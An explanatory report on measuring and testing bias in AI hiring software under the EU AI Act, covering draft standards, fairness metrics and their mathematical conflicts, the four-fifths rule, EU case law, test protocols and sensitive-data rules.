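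One entry in the catalogue, Simpson's paradox, shows how a simple comparison can mislead. Suppose 80 women and 20 men apply for a popular job, and the software shortlists 8 of the women and 1 of the men. For a job that is harder to fill, 20 women and 80 men apply, and it shortlists 10 of the women and 36 of the men. Women have the higher success rate for both jobs: 10% against 5%, and 50% against 45%. Across both jobs combined, however, the software shortlists 18% of the women and 37% of the men, because most of the women applied for the popular job, where it shortlisted fewer applicants. A standard that requires providers to compare women and men therefore has to specify whether they should do so for each vacancy or across all of them.

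The report is less useful for deciding which differences are unfair, because a company would already need to know what is unjust to apply its definition of fairness. The definition, which Mittelstadt quotes, refers to treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and doesn't result from "favouritism or unjust discrimination".

TS 12791 is more practical and consists largely of requirements. Organisations have to identify the people whom unwanted bias could affect, document where their data came from and consider groups at risk even if the data doesn't label them. This last requirement matters in hiring because a CV may not give the applicant's ethnicity but may include a name, a school and a postcode that together indicate it. Organisations that combine data sets must also check whether doing so creates new biases. For instance, if nearly all the ranking company's CVs from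 people over 55 come from a hospital, the software may learn to treat older people as suited almost exclusively to nursing.

The specification also warns that turning scores into a fixed order, as ranking software does, can amplify small biases. If 40 applicants have scores spread evenly between 70 and 71 out of 100, a bias of half a point can move someone about 20 places, which may decide whether a recruiter opens their CV.

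ISO/IEC's specification takes much the same approach to limits as the draft risk standard. The organisation chooses its tolerances for incorrect results before it evaluates the system, expresses any criteria for outputs as numbers and documents its reasons. If the system works less well for some groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must also declare who took part in the decision, and those people must indicate whether they are satisfied. This is a useful addition, although the organisation can still choose people who are likely to agree with it.

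Neither document can serve as a harmonised standard, because neither is a European standard written at the Commission's request. A technical report contains information but no requirements, so a provider has nothing to comply with. A technical specification can contain requirements, but standards bodies use it when they have not reached consensus or the subject is still developing. TS 12791 has a European edition, but that edition is not a European standard, as *Standardised bias?* also notes.

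The Commission's October 2026 proposal might eventually give some technical specifications legal effect. Even then, TS 12791 would be a poor substitute for prEN 18283. The specification covers only classification and regression (roughly, sorting things into categories and predicting numbers). SC 42 also wrote it for worldwide use, and Mittelstadt points out that, unlike standards written for the AI Act, international standards don't have to address risks to fundamental rights.

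### The division of work with the data set standard

A second draft standard for Article 10, prEN 18284, covers the quality of data sets in general. DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes its subject as creating and managing data sets, with metrics for whether they are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Working group 3 reviewed the two drafts together at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026.

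In the June 2025 outlines, the data set draft covered data from planning and collection to labelling, release, maintenance and retirement. Where a provider had to remove bias from data or annotations, the draft referred to the bias standard. The ranking company would use prEN 18284 to check whether it has enough CVs from people over 55 and whether the employment dates in them are correct. It would use prEN 18283 to find out whether recruiters had unfairly labelled those people as unsuitable, and to correct any such labels.

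The data set draft also covered the independence of test data from training data. For example, a job applicant may send almost the same CV to six employers. If four copies are in the training data and two are in the test data, the software will seem better at judging new applicants than it is. This kind of error could also hide a bias, so a provider can't rely on a bias test until it has dealt with any dependence between the two sets.

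Representativeness falls under both standards because a shortage of older applicants is a defect in the data set and also a possible cause of bias. The two drafts therefore need to agree on whom the data must represent, which Article 10 leaves open. TS 12791 defines the target population as the group about whom the system will process data. For hiring software, that means the people who apply. JTC 21 could adopt this definition, which is easy to use because the company can count applicants. But it leaves out people who don't apply because they expect to be rejected. If a firm's reputation has kept older people away for years, a data set with hardly any of them would count as representative.

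### What equality bodies need from the documentation

Equality bodies are public authorities that help victims of discrimination and investigate complaints. Equinet, their European network of 47 members, published Mittelstadt's guide for them. He advises them to follow the standards closely, because the standards will largely determine what providers test and write down.

Under the original Article 77 of the Act, equality bodies that their government has designated can request any documentation created under the Act, in accessible language and format, if they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to establish what happened, they can ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, to organise a test of the system. This could help the nurse in 80th place, who can't see the ranking or compare herself with other applicants.

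According to the guide, an equality body needs to know where the training and test data came from and how people collected, cleaned and labelled them, since gaps and old prejudices often enter at these stages. It should also examine how the provider decided which biases were unwanted. That decision may itself be biased, for example if the ranking company compares women with men and older with younger applicants but never looks at older women.

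Mittelstadt doesn't expect the standards to settle whether a difference is unlawful. They can specify how to measure it, but an equality body will still have to argue about what the difference means. His guide's list of unsolved problems includes unclear thresholds, the use of statistics in court, and discrimination against groups that the law doesn't protect. For example, if the documentation shows that the ranking software disadvantages people who lost their jobs when a factory closed, an equality body may be able to prove the difference and still have no legal case.

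## Measures of bias and why they conflict

An equality body that wants to prove that software produces different results for different groups first has to decide what to compare, such as how many people the software selects from each group or how many good applicants it misses in each. These measures are called fairness metrics, numbers that show how a system's treatment of people or its performance differs between groups. Researchers have developed hundreds of them, according to Mittelstadt. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Omnibus specifies how to measure bias, which leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and the interpretation of discrimination law.

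### The confusion matrix and four metrics

Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs through the ranking company's software, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Recruiters who can't see the scores judge 500 of the group A applicants and 250 of the group B applicants suitable. The company counts an applicant as selected if the software ranks them high enough for a recruiter to open their CV. A confusion matrix for each group sorts its applicants by whether the recruiters judged them suitable and whether the software selected them.

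| | A, selected | A, not selected | B, selected | B, not selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 400 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Unsuitable | 50 | 450 | 75 | 675 |

Suitable people the software selects are true positives (TP), and those it rejects are false negatives (FN). Unsuitable people it selects are false positives (FP), and those it rejects are true negatives (TN). Most fairness metrics compare rates calculated from these counts.

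| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 45% | 27.5% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 88.9% | 72.7% |

Four common metrics each require one or two of these rates to be equal across groups:

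- **Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates. It expresses the idea that opportunities should reach all groups in proportion to their numbers. The software fails it.
- **Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates, so that a suitable person has the same chance whichever group they belong to. The software passes.
- **Equalised odds** requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Its idea is that people who are equally suitable should face the same odds, so the software may not be more generous to unsuitable people from one group either. The software passes.
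- **Predictive parity** requires equal precision, so that a selection means the same thing for everyone. The software fails.

The names of bias metrics vary between authors. CEN-CENELEC's edition of TR 24027 includes among its metrics "predictive equality", which usually means equal false positive rates, not equal precision.

A suitable applicant from group B might be content with this software, because her CV has the same 80% chance of being read as that of a suitable applicant from group A. But about one in nine of the group A CVs a recruiter opens comes from an unsuitable applicant, compared with more than one in four from group B, so he may start to skip group B. A representative of group B will notice that the recruiter reads 275 CVs from that group and 450 from group A. The company could also report overall accuracy, the share of all applicants whom the software classifies correctly.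 This is 85% for group A and 87.5% for group B, so on that metric the software looks slightly better for group B.

Every metric here except demographic parity depends on knowing who is suitable. Suppose prejudiced recruiters had marked another 250 suitable people in group B as unsuitable. If the software selected these people at the same 10% rate as others marked unsuitable, it would have selected only 225 of the 500 suitable people in group B, a true positive rate of 45%. The company would still calculate a rate of 80% and conclude that the software satisfied equalised odds.

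This is why Mittelstadt's guide recommends demographic parity for cases such as hiring, where past data are probably prejudiced and nobody agrees on the right answers. It recommends equal opportunity for cancer screening, where doctors can eventually establish who was ill and the main harm is a missed case. The guide also distinguishes "bias preserving" metrics, which take the existing situation as a neutral starting point, from "bias transforming" ones, which don't. But demographic parity ignores suitability. The company could meet it by selecting another 175 people from group B at random, which would help few of the suitable people it had missed.

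### The impossibility theorems

The company can't fix the two failures by adjusting the software until everything is equal. To see why, let n be a group's size and p its base rate, the share of its members who are suitable. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable people the software misses, or 1 − TPR.

The group has n × p suitable people, so TP = n × p × (1 − FNR). It has n × (1 − p) unsuitable people, so FP = n × (1 − p) × FPR. The definition of precision also gives FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting the first two expressions into the third and rearranging gives:

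FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 for group A and 1/3 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.1 for group B. The first factor depends only on the applicants and is three times as large for group A. If both error rates are equal across the groups, the middle factor must be three times as large for group B, so its precision must be lower. If the company instead raised group B's precision to 88.9% and still found 80% of the group's suitable members, group B's false positive rate would have to be 3.3%, a third of group A's.

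Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were broadly correct. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a classification with equal precision can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. One exception is software that never selects an unsuitable person, because its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

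The ranking company's software also produces scores, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for those. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 70%, 70% are in fact suitable, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: suitable people have the same average score in both groups.
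- Balance for the negative class: unsuitable people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the software predicts perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If suitable people average y and unsuitable people average x, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For group A, where p = 1/2, this gives x = 1 − y. For group B, where p = 1/4, it gives x = (1 − y)/3. Both equations hold for the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means every suitable person scores 100% and every unsuitable person scores zero. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a human recruiter's.

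Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds because, when the error rates are equal, the gap between the groups' selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the example this is 25 points × 0.7, or 17.5 points. The gap closes only if base rates are equal or the software selects unsuitable people at the same rate as suitable ones. Better prediction widens the gap, and perfect software would select 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

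Some measures can be satisfied together. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, examined six common measures and found 12 combinations that can be satisfied at the same time but can't be extended with any of the other measures. Seven of these combinations contain two measures and five contain three.

### Approximate fairness

Few companies need exact equality, and the conflict is milder when small differences between groups are allowed. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision are mathematically possible when each may differ between groups by a set amount. They found many possible combinations with a tolerance of five percentage points and base rates less than 20 points apart. They describe base rate gaps of 10 to 15 points as common, so this finding would cover many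 real cases.

Although the example's base rates are 25 points apart, all three of group B's rates could still be within five points of group A's. If the software found the same 200 suitable people in group B but wrongly selected 38 others instead of 75, group B's precision would be 84% and its false positive rate 5.1%. But the software would still be about twice as likely to select an unsuitable person from group A as one from group B, because five points is a large difference between small rates. Group B's selection rate would also fall to 23.8%, further from demographic parity.

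Bell and colleagues also tested five real data sets. In US employment data, where the base rates of men and women differ by about four points, they could meet all three constraints for a selection of any size. For a Ukrainian school exam in German, with an 18-point gap between rural and urban pupils, they couldn't meet them for any size. Even with a 6-point gap between girls and boys in another exam, the method failed, probably because so few pupils in either group had the outcome in question. Dividing people more finely, for example by race and sex together, tends to widen the gaps in base rates and make the constraints harder to meet. Selecting fewer people tends to make them easier to meet, which helps in hiring.

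These tests show only that a set of people satisfying the constraints exists. The researchers' program knew the true outcomes when it searched for that set, but a company has to find one from CVs, before anyone knows how the applicants would perform.

Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), two of whom worked at LinkedIn, proposed a more practical method in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. It adjusts a finished model's output to come as near as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. In their experiments it improved all three with little loss of performance. An EU employer would need legal advice before using such a method, because adjusting results separately for men and women could itself be direct discrimination. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites further tests on 18 real data sets, which found that the theorems often overstate the practical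 trade-offs.

None of this contradicts the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, and that the requirement tightens as the tolerance shrinks. Someone still has to choose that tolerance, and five points leaves more room than half a point. A provider therefore can't use the theorems to excuse a large gap without first checking how far it could narrow the gap.

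### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit is the four-fifths rule in US employment law, which is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines define selection procedures broadly enough to cover AI screening tools. An employer that fails the test can still defend its procedure as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

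The ranking software fails because 27.5% divided by 45% is 0.61. It would pass if it selected 360 people from group B instead of 275, but only 250 are suitable, so at least 110 of those selected would be unsuitable. It would also pass if the company cut group A's selections from 450 to 343, which would help no one in group B. Mittelstadt calls this kind of solution "levelling down" and warns that it appeals to providers because it needs no new data or resources.

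The ratio also gives odd results when acceptance rates are very high or very low. An employer that accepts 96% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects the second group five times as often. An employer that accepts 3% of one group and 2% of another fails with 0.67, although the rates differ by only one person in a hundred. Any single number will have some defect like this, and the 80% threshold has no special justification beyond convenience and long use.

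The US government no longer supports the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, plans to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, it projected a final action for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reported that experts still advised employers to check for adverse impact. The objection is based on the US Constitution, so it does not directly affect EU law, but a European committee that copied the 80% figure could no longer cite settled American practice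 in support.

### How EU courts decide

EU courts have never had a four-fifths rule. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) reviewed the case law on indirect discrimination and found that judges seldom set a percentage, instead using phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" and deciding case by case. In one judgment, the European Court of Justice found it enough that women made up 80% of the people a rule disadvantaged, and in others the figure was between 87% and 89%. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably be "quite insufficient".

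Unlike the American ratio, these percentages describe who makes up the disadvantaged group. The ranking software clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but group B makes up only 57% of the people it did not select, which would fall below even the Advocate General's 60%.

This way of counting also gives small minorities less protection, as Wachter and colleagues point out. If only 200 people from group B had applied and the software had selected them at the same rate as before, they would make up 21% of those not selected. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, the Court described a better approach, which is to compare the proportions of each group who can and can't satisfy the disputed rule.

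A smaller disparity may still indicate discrimination if it persists for a long time. The EU Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. A company that tests its software on one region's applicants may therefore have measured the wrong population. Claimants don't always need statistics, since a court can infer discrimination from common sense or circumstantial evidence. In *Parris*, which concerned a survivor's pension, the Court refused to recognise discrimination that arose only from the combination of age and sexual orientation. A provider should still test for combined effects, because they can harm people whether or not a court recognises them, but it can't assume that a court will treat a measured disparity as discrimination.

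Wachter and colleagues conclude that developers can't build the legal test into software, because judges have to make these choices in context. They want developers to produce consistent evidence for judges instead, and propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. Among people with a relevant attribute in common, it compares a group's share of the unsuccessful people with its share of the successful ones. If the first share is larger, there is a disparity. The measure gives the size of the disparity but has no threshold for passing.

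Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are a real case of the Simpson's paradox that TR 24027 warns about. In a subset of the data, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones, which suggests bias against women. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Adjusted for department, the figures were 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted, a slight difference in women's favour.

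The choice of conditioning attribute can decide the result. In the ranking example, group B makes up 57% of those not selected but only 38% of those selected, a large disparity. Among suitable applicants, however, it makes up a third of both, and among unsuitable applicants 60% of both. The disparity disappears because conditioning on suitability turns the measure into equalised odds. If the recruiters' judgements of suitability were prejudiced, the calculation would hide that prejudice. Conditioning on the vacancy seems safer, but conditioning on unbroken employment would hide the problem the company found with career gaps. Wachter and colleagues accept that the right attributes depend on context, so their measure gives the argument in court a structure but does not settle it.

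Research since the AI Act has mostly supported this use of metrics as evidence. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) points out that a claimant alleging indirect discrimination must identify both a disadvantaged and an advantaged group. *It's complicated* (2025) adds that discrimination on several grounds at once challenges the traditional legal categories. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), on hiring algorithms, explains that a court may find a system discriminatory even if it passes a fairness metric, or lawful even if it disadvantages a group, because no metric can assess the employer's justification. It still recommends using metrics to find risks. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* likewise treats a fairness audit as a way to look for indirect discrimination in advance.

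### What a standard could require

The public summary of prEN 18283 leaves open whether JTC 21 will prescribe one metric for every system, prescribe one for each use, or let providers choose a metric and require them to justify the choice.

A single metric would let buyers such as employers compare vendors' results, and would stop vendors from making the arbitrary choices that the Commission wants to rule out. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) argues that without clear guidance on fairness, AI systems may perpetuate existing biases, and sketches a framework of quantified criteria. But no metric suits every high-risk system. Demographic parity makes sense for shortlisting applicants but little sense for diagnosing a disease that is more common in one group. Predictive parity is easy to reach in harmful ways. The ranking company could achieve it by selecting another 100 unsuitable people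 from group A, which would lower that group's precision to 72.7% without changing group B's results.

Prescribing a metric for each use avoids the mismatch, because the people who write the rule can consider which mistake does the most harm in that use. They would also debate the choice once, with unions, employers and equality bodies able to comment, instead of leaving hundreds of companies to decide in private. Mittelstadt's table of justified uses could serve as a first draft. But one metric may not suit every case within a use. Demographic parity might suit software that shortlists applicants for ordinary office jobs, where many of them could do the work, but suit a search for surgeons less well if training records reliably show who is qualified. JTC 21 would also need to write several more standards when it is already late with the general ones.

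The argument for letting providers choose a metric and justify it is that this fits the law best. EU courts look at the whole situation, so a judge can use a provider's explanation of what harm it was looking for and why its metric would detect it. A provider that passes a compulsory test may not investigate further. Mittelstadt advises equality bodies against seeking one set of tests for all high-risk systems, and wants them to press providers for a range of metrics and groups. The weakness of this approach is that the provider chooses, and a company with good legal advice can justify almost any choice. A clause that required only reasons would probably also fail the Commission's test on arbitrary choices.

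A general standard should probably let providers choose and justify their own metric but require them to report certain figures. The selection rates, error rates and precision in the ranking example all come from eight counts, four for each group. If providers had to report those counts for every group they compare, and separately for each type of vacancy, an equality body that disagreed with a provider's metric could calculate its own. A later standard for hiring could then make demographic parity the default and require the provider to explain any gap, much as a court would. The counts would still depend on whose CVs the provider tested and who judged the candidates suitable.

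## Turning a measure of bias into a repeatable test

Even if JTC 21 agreed on a bias metric, two laboratories could apply it to the same software and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a standard told every provider of hiring software to compare true positive rates, the share of suitable applicants whom the software ranks high enough for a recruiter to read. One laboratory might use nurses' CVs and the other accountants', or one might count the top 50 applicants as selected and the other the top 30. The Commission wants reproducible tests, so the standard would also need a protocol that fixes such choices before anyone sees a result.

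For the ranking company, a protocol might contain these rules:

| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Groups | Compare women with men, three age bands, the main ethnic groups, and each combination of sex and age |
| Test population | Use the past year's applicants, separately for each type of job |
| Correct answer | Three recruiters judge each CV without seeing the score, and the majority decides |
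| Cut-off | Count applicants as selected down to the rank where recruiters usually stop reading |
| Statistical test | The whole 95% interval for the gap between two groups must be within 5 points |
| Retesting | Repeat the test after every change to the model and at least once a year |

### Groups, applicants and cut-offs

A provider that divides applicants by two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and whether they have a disability has 60 combinations. CVs from 3,000 suitable applicants would give it an average of 50 per combination, too few to conclude much about any of them. ISO/IEC's specification on unwanted bias, TS 12791, tells organisations to evaluate how well their data cover relevant combinations of groups, but lets them decide which are relevant. A protocol should instead list the comparisons that count towards the verdict and treat any others as leads for further testing.

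It should also name the group that the others are compared with. US practice uses the group with the highest selection rate, which can distort the result when that group is tiny. If the software selects 8 of the 10 applicants from one small group and half of those from every other group, all the large groups fail the four-fifths rule because of those ten people.

The choice of test population can matter even more. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model recommends them or not based on how they play. Across all jobs combined, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

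The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as a failure only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% failed, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately. This may be impractical for the ranking company, because many of its vacancies attract only a few dozen people. Grouping vacancies by type of job is a reasonable compromise if the protocol defines the types.

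Ranking software also has no natural cutoff between selected and rejected candidates. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The ratio of selection rates is 0.82 if the laboratory counts everyone above the median as selected, but 0.64 if it counts only the top tenth. A recruiter who reads the top 30 of 300 CVs sees only the top tenth, so a test at the median would pass software that fails at the cutoff the recruiter uses.

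### How many people a test needs

Two laboratories that follow identical rules but draw different CVs will still get different results by chance. For a true positive rate p measured on n suitable people, the 95% interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 suitable people in a group and a rate of 80%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 11 percentage points either way. Two laboratories testing the same software on different samples of this size could find 73% and 87% without either making a mistake. With 250 suitable people, the margin falls to about 5 points.

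The gap between two groups' rates is more uncertain than either rate alone, because the uncertainty in both rates contributes to it. In the earlier example, the software found 80% of the 500 suitable people in group A and 80% of the 250 in group B, so it passed the test of equal opportunity. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from 6 percentage points in favour of group A to 6 in favour of group B.

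A company can calculate in advance how many people it needs. To detect a difference between the rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, meaning that the test finds a real difference of that size four times out of five, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives about 1,090 suitable people per group. If a quarter of group B's applicants are suitable, the company needs about 4,360 applicants from group B. If group B makes up 5% of all applicants, it needs records of about 87,000 people in total. Few small vendors will have that many records for one type of job.

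Many protocols would pass the software unless the test finds a statistically significant gap. With 50 suitable people per group, such a test detects a real 5-point gap only about 9% of the time, so a company improves its chances of passing by testing fewer people. The rule in the table reverses this incentive because the company has to show that the gap is within the limit. Even if the software finds 80% of suitable people in both groups, and so has no gap, the company needs about 1,350 suitable people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

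That rule rewards large tests, but no provider could meet it for a very small minority. The protocol would need a fallback, such as combining several years of data, or reporting the interval and explaining why it is so wide. Either seems better than letting a system pass only because the group was too small for the test to detect bias.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If a laboratory makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the software is unbiased. Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction changes the results. Bommasani and colleagues found that 46 positions failed for Hispanic applicants before a standard correction and about 6 after it. For Black applicants, the share of failing positions fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. The researchers reported both sets of figures because a regulator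 might investigate an employer on the uncorrected ones, but anyone writing a protocol with a pass mark has to choose which set to use.

### Who decides which applicants are suitable

A true positive rate is only as good as the labels, the recorded judgements of who is suitable.

Past hiring decisions are the easiest labels to obtain, but a test against them only measures how well the software agrees with past employers. Pymetrics trained its models on similar labels, using the game results of at least 50 current employees as examples of suitable people and random profiles from its database as examples of unsuitable ones. If nearly all of an employer's staff are young men, a model trained this way may learn to give higher scores to people who play the games like young men.

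A test could use later job performance instead, but this exists only for people whom employers hired. Mittelstadt describes the same problem at a bank, which never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid a loan. The nurse in 80th place has no performance record with the employer, so the test would leave her out, although it is meant to protect people like her.

A panel of recruiters can judge all applicants, including those whom employers rejected, but the recruiters may disagree. Suppose two of them each mark a quarter of the CVs as suitable and agree on 80% of them overall. They would agree on 62.5% by chance alone, so Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, is only 0.47. TS 12791 requires suppliers of data to disclose how well their annotators agreed, which helps a buyer spot careless labelling. This disclosure won't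 reveal a prejudice that all the annotators share.

Labelling errors can even create a gap where none exists. Suppose the software selects 80% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people in both groups, but the panel wrongly marks a tenth of the unsuitable applicants in each group as suitable. Group A now appears to have 550 suitable people, of whom the software selected 405, or 74%. Group B appears to have 325, of whom it selected about 208, or 64%. The software and the panel treated both groups the same way, but the 10-point gap appears because group B has more unsuitable applicants, so mislabelled people make up more of its "suitable" total.

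A second laboratory with a more careful panel would find a smaller gap or none. The protocol therefore has to fix the panel's instructions, the number of recruiters per CV and how they settle disagreements. It could also require a second panel to judge a sample of the same CVs, to show how much the verdict depends on the judges.

### Sensitive data and the new Article 4a

To test for ethnic bias, the ranking company has to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The company can therefore compare women with men under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups or people with and without a disability.

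Article 10(5) of the original AI Act provided one for high-risk systems. The European Union deleted that paragraph in July 2026 and moved its contents to a new Article 4a, which lets providers process such data "exceptionally" and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
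- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not send the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
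- Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not do.

These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR. A recital links the new Article 4a to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, so the article allows the company to use the data but leaves its other duties in place, such as informing applicants. Under the amended Article 2(7), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, "without prejudice to" Article 4a and one other article.

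The amendment extended the exception to employers and others who deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, though it does not oblige any of them to look for bias. It also made the exception available earlier, because Article 4a is among the Act's general provisions, which already apply. The ranking company can therefore start testing well before its high-risk duties begin in December 2027. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the requirement of strict necessity, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps it.

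Two of the conditions make a test harder to repeat. The ban on access by other parties could prevent the company from giving its data to a second laboratory. The laboratory might instead send its program to the company and receive only the counts, but it would then have to trust the company's records. The company must also delete the data, so it may have none left for a retest when it updates its software a few months after correcting a bias. It would then have to ask new applicants for their ethnicity and could no longer compare the old and new versions on the same people.

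Applicants may also choose not to provide the data, even when testers have permission to use them. Only 40% of the applicants in the pymetrics data stated their race. If people who expect discrimination are less likely to answer, the test will miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

### Proxies and invented CVs

One way to avoid asking is to guess ethnicity from names or postcodes. Such a guess, known as a proxy, tends to hide differences between groups. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, with the selection rates of 45% and 27.5% from the earlier example. The true ratio of these rates is 0.61. If the proxy identifies 80% of each group correctly, it assigns 260 people to group B, 180 of whom belong to group A. The measured selection rates are then 44.5% and 39.6%, and their ratio is 0.89, so the software passes the four-fifths rule.

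A laboratory can correct for these errors if it knows how often the proxy is wrong, but it needs a sample of people whose ethnicity it knows to find this out. The errors may also be related to how the software treats people. If the software reacts to unfamiliar names, the people the proxy identifies most easily are those the software treats worst, and the measured gap could be too large. Guessing someone's ethnicity probably also counts as processing sensitive data, so using a proxy may not avoid the legal problem.

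A company can test CV-ranking software by writing pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and checking whether the software ranks them differently. Researchers used a related method to test employers, sending about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues report that applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination in 7% of the positions in that experiment.

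Paired tests need far fewer people. Suppose the software selects both CVs in 270 of 1,000 pairs and neither in 680. In 35 pairs it selects only the CV with a group A name, and in 15 only the one with a group B name. If the name made no difference, the 50 uneven pairs should split about equally, and a split of 35 to 15 would be very unlikely. Yet the selection rates are 30.5% for group A names and 28.5% for group B names, a difference of only 2 percentage points. A laboratory that compared these rates as if they came from 2,000 unrelated people would find no statistically significant difference. The protocol therefore has to specify the statistical test as well as the design.

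But a paired test finds only the biases that someone thought to test for when writing the CVs. If the software marks down career gaps, it will mark them down equally for both names, and the test will miss any disadvantage to women who took parental leave. Synthetic data generated from real CVs can include such patterns, but generating it requires knowing how the patterns differ between ethnic groups, which again requires sensitive data. Under Article 4a the company should probably start with invented CVs, document which biases they can't detect, and use real data on ethnicity to test for those.

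### Why language models are harder to test

The ranking company might replace its own model with a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It would give the model a vacancy and a CV and ask for a written assessment and a score.

The wording of the request then becomes part of what the laboratory is testing. In an invented example, the laboratory tries five reasonable wordings on the same CVs and finds gaps in favour of group A of 1, 4, −2, 6 and 1 points. The average is 2 points, but if the five are a sample of the wordings recruiters might use, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 6. A provider could choose the third wording and report a 2-point advantage for group B. Adding more CVs would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the wordings.

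A language model can also give different answers to the same request, because its output is usually partly random. Pymetrics' models always give the same result for the same game data. This let Bommasani and colleagues calculate how 939 applicants would have done with each of 495 models, including models for jobs they never applied for. With a language model, a laboratory would have to repeat each request several times or turn the randomness off. It would also have to record the exact version of the model.

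Free text is even harder to test because it doesn't fit into a confusion matrix. A model might describe a woman as a caring colleague and a man with the same CV as a natural leader, while giving both a score of 80. Someone has to decide whether that difference counts as bias and, if so, how much. A second language model could grade thousands of such texts cheaply, but it may have the same bias as the first. TS 12791 doesn't cover this kind of output.

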